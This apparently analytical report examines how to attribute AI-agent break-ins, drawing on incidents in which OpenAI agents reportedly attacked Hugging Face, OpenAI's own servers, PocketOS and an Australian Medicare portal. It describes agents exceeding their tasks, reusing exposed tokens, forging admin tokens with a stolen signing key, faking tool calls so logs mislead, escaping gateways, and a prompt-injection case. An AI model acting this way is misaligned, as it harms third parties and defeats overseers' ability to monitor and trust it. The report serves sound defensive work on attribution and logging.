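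Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent system that carried out thousands of actions from short-lived sandboxes. The company thought the system was built on a harness for security research. It didn't know which model the system used, or whether that model ran on a provider's servers or the attacker's own, and it named no operator. Of the five facts in a full credential, the company could only guess at one, the code.

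Hugging Face knew far more about what the agents had done. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions by matching logs the agents had left on a sandbox with logs from its own platform. An investigator can therefore have a detailed record of an attack without knowing whom to contact.

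### How OpenAI recognized its own agents

On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. That activity came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems and was not part of the Hugging Face break-in.

While following up the alarm, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that agents had been using. On 20 July, they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

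Three pieces of evidence connected the two investigations:

| Evidence | What OpenAI had | What Hugging Face had |
|---|---|---|
| Two credentials | copies among the agents' files | a record of replacing them after the break-in |
| The storage account | the agents' files in it | the same account in its own investigation |
| The name of an internal OpenAI server | the server itself | the name in its own investigation |

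The credentials alone would have been weak evidence of a connection, since different intruders can steal the same password. The server name and the storage account make a coincidence very unlikely, and the two companies had collected their records separately. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

None of this evidence was a signed identity, and OpenAI might have taken much longer without the unrelated alarm on 19 July. But better identification wouldn't necessarily have prevented the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs. On 27 June, for example, staff correctly traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but let it continue after the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.

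### From the company to single agents

Once OpenAI knew that ExploitGym was involved, it could look up which runs and models had taken part. In its report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and some of it to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so working out what each one had done was harder.

Two employees of METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating this question. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

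The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. To attribute a message, they looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote it. After trying this on 100 randomly chosen messages, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

This is good coverage, but the investigators did not get the fuller set of transcripts until mid-August, five weeks after the attack. On their first two visits, they had only about 285. The transcripts also did not show when each action happened, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

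An instance identifier in every request would have made some of this work unnecessary. The names the agents gave themselves were a poor substitute. The founder of the main board called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and a later agent with the same task chose a similar name. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent. A name typed into a message also doesn't prove who typed it.

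Even perfect identifiers would have missed an important part of how the agents were organized. The later PHASEONE agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, nine had received assignments that originated with it. A delegation chain in a token records a transfer of authority through an issuer, but these agents read a message and decided to help, so their tokens would have shown separate agents, each working for its own evaluation.

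The transcripts are also imperfect evidence. In about 7% of them, an agent had faked tool calls, so the command it appeared to run wasn't the one that ran. METR found only small experiments of this kind, but couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be right if the logs recorded the command an agent sent but the machine ran a different one. In that case, signing the logs wouldn't have exposed the fakes.

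METR also had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had removed anything from the transcripts. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. They might have edited messages, although METR considers this unlikely. If an outside custodian had received regular cryptographic digests of the transcripts and the message board, the investigators could have checked for later changes.

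### The Medicare portal

The Australian case involved a website with public statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI had given an agent a research task about public spending on medicine. When the site refused some of its requests on 18 June, the agent got around the restrictions. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

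According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent also wrote files to an internal server, and three other government bodies may have been affected. How the agent got in is not public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

Services Australia, which runs the portal, had not noticed the break-in. OpenAI found it only on 11 August, while reviewing its models' behaviour, and told the agency 30 days later in an email to a mailbox for reports of security flaws.

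| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorized access | 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim noticed | by 16 July | not until OpenAI wrote |
| OpenAI connected it to its agents | 20 July (9 days) | 11 August (54 days) |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (84 days) |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July (10 days) | 24 September (98 days) |

Some of the last delay was on the government's side. Services Australia took five days to pass the email to the country's cyber security agency, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports delays in Canberra, based on emails and texts.

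### Whose credential the agent used

What a signed identity can add depends on whether the agent used its own credential, one it had found, or none.

In May, OpenAI's agents built an early message board using a credential that the company had given them for downloading software. Many workloads shared the credential, so it couldn't show which agent had written a message. OpenAI removed it from new workloads in early July, after agents had taken over the server. A separate credential for each run would have identified the writer of every message.

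Ganesan lists another case, Comment and Control, from a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. A malicious title on a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents that ran automatically on a code-hosting service. The agents then leaked the repositories' passwords and keys through the same service. With signed identities, the host could have identified exactly which agent leaked them, but the host's records would list the outsider who wrote the title as the author of the proposed change. Anyone who later used the stolen keys would appear under the key owners' names.

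In April, a coding agent used a token it had found to delete the database of PocketOS, a software company. Such a token identifies only the account it belongs to, which Ganesan counts among the general failures of current systems. If the agent was PocketOS's own, the company could identify it from its session history, but Hugging Face had no such history.

On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Any request made with one of these tokens would have pointed Hugging Face to the token's owner, whose only mistake was exposing it. Because other agents could also use the tokens, even proof that a particular token was used wouldn't identify the agent that used it.

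The agents also forged tokens. On 13 July, they stole the key that an internal OpenAI system used to sign its tokens and used it to make an administrator token, which the system accepted. Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model found the leftover key material and made another. Both tokens had valid signatures, but no issuer had approved them. An issuer of agent identities therefore has to keep its signing key where the agents can't reach it, preferably in hardware.

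During the Hugging Face attack, an agent took over an application that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal and required no login. The Medicare portal may not have required one either, since it served public statistics and no account of the case mentions a credential. A service without a login can identify callers only by their network addresses, and several of the agents in July sent their traffic through other people's machines.

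### What a signed identity would have revealed

The table below is this report's analysis, not a finding by OpenAI, METR or the Australian government. It assumes that every agent had a credential naming the user, agent, instance, code and model, that the operator's gateway attached the credential to each request passing through it, and that the receiving service logged it. The gateway has to attach the credential because an agent using somebody else's token has no reason to identify itself.

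| Case | Credential used | User | Role | Instance | Code | Model | Who would have learned this, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's message board, May | its own | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | OpenAI, at the first message |
| Comment and Control | its own | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | the code host, at the first leak |
| Hugging Face, May | found | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Hugging Face, on 13 May |
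| Hugging Face, July | found or forged | wrong person | no | no | no | no | nobody |
| PocketOS | found | possibly | possibly | possibly | possibly | possibly | the service that accepted the token, at the deletion, if the request went through the agent's platform |
| Medicare portal | apparently none | possibly | possibly | possibly | possibly | possibly | Services Australia, on 18 June, if the request went through OpenAI's gateway |

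The two rows for Hugging Face show why the gateway matters. On 13 May, an agent in a different experiment, with internet access through a controlled gateway, tried an exposed Hugging Face token while looking for a file. Fifty-nine days before the July break-in, a signature from that gateway would have shown Hugging Face that an OpenAI agent was using someone else's token. OpenAI has no evidence that its agents' use of such tokens in May was connected to the July attack, but an early complaint from Hugging Face might have led OpenAI to tighten its controls.

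In July, the agents' requests reached Hugging Face by routes that OpenAI didn't control. Once an agent gets out of its operator's network, its requests no longer pass through the gateway that would sign them, so signed identities are least likely to be present in the break-ins where victims most need them.

Even where the answer is "yes", Hugging Face would have learned less from the token than OpenAI would. It would have received the name of an unreleased model, the hash of a private program and a run number that only OpenAI could look up. The token would have listed the user as an evaluation job or the employee responsible for it, though nobody had asked for a break-in. The issuer's name would have been the most useful entry, because Hugging Face would have known which company to call.

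### Refusing unsigned requests

If Hugging Face had refused every request without an agent's signature, the agents' July requests would have failed unless the agents could get one. Requests from ordinary browsers and researchers' scripts would also have failed, because they aren't signed. A rule for agents alone is hard to enforce because an unsigned request from an agent can look just like one from a script. Few websites check such signatures so far, and a site that required them today would turn away most of its visitors.

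Hugging Face could limit the rule to uploads, since the break-in began with a malicious dataset. That would affect fewer people, but anyone can create a key pair and sign an upload, so the company would have to accept signatures only from operators it knew. This would shut out students and small developers. OpenAI would surely have been on the list, so an agent that still had access to OpenAI's signing gateway would have got in, though Hugging Face could have traced the upload at once.

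Requiring a signed identity on the Medicare portal would burden the public, because the site exists to let anyone read health statistics. The agent's mistake was to go beyond those statistics. The government could leave the public pages open and require a signed identity for the other files, but it had already meant to keep those files closed. A flaw that let the agent past the existing restrictions might have let it past the new check too.

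### Binding tokens to keys

Key binding would have made the 14 exposed tokens useless to the agents, because the dataset contained the tokens but presumably not the users' private keys. It would also have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the agent had found only the token. But key binding wouldn't have identified anyone, because a refused request doesn't reveal who sent it.

Key binding also makes more work for users. A researcher can paste an ordinary token into a script and run the script on a laptop, a university cluster or a rented server. With a key-bound token, each of those machines would also need a private key. Some people would copy the key along with the token, and a public dataset could then expose both.

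Later in the attack, the agents controlled some of Hugging Face's own machines and could probably have used any key on them. Ganesan expects keys held in hardware to block several of the thefts he lists, but he hasn't tested this.

### Logging what leaves the operator's network

Operators don't need anyone else's cooperation to record their agents' outgoing requests. An entry for the Medicare case might look like this, with made-up identifiers:

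```
time         18 June 2026, 04:12:07 UTC
run          eval-3381, agent 172
model        research-model-b
destination  Medicare statistics portal
request      digest of the full request
```

With such a log, OpenAI could have searched for traffic to Hugging Face as soon as it read the disclosure on 16 July. AI researchers routinely download models and datasets from Hugging Face, so the search would have returned many legitimate requests. It would also have missed traffic that went through other companies' machines. But agents had been trying to fetch test material from Hugging Face since 8 July, and any requests from ExploitGym runs would have looked suspicious.

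The log has to record which run sent each request as well as where the request went. If agents send requests through a shared internal service, a log at the edge of the network may show only the service's name. In that case, each run needs its own credential for the service, and the service has to pass on the run's identifier. The log must also be stored where the agents can't reach it, since they gained control of an internal server more than once.

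OpenAI says its original controls were meant to address risks including uncontrolled traffic and poor attribution of models' network actions. Since July, it has restricted outgoing traffic to approved destinations, added independent firewalls and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. OpenAI, which now knows what to look for, estimates that its own new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

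If 20,000 agents each made 5,000 requests and each log entry took 500 bytes, the log would fill 50 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage once agents work for customers, because a thief or a court could obtain a log of every site that Alice's agent visits.

Deleting the log sooner would protect her better, but OpenAI found the Medicare break-in after 54 days and would already have deleted the entry if it had kept the log for only 30. Keeping the log for six months would have been enough in both cases.

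A log is also useful only if the operator reads it and tells the victim. By 11 August, OpenAI knew which company's agent had entered the Medicare portal, and when. It then took 30 days to send an email, and no credential or log would have shortened that delay.
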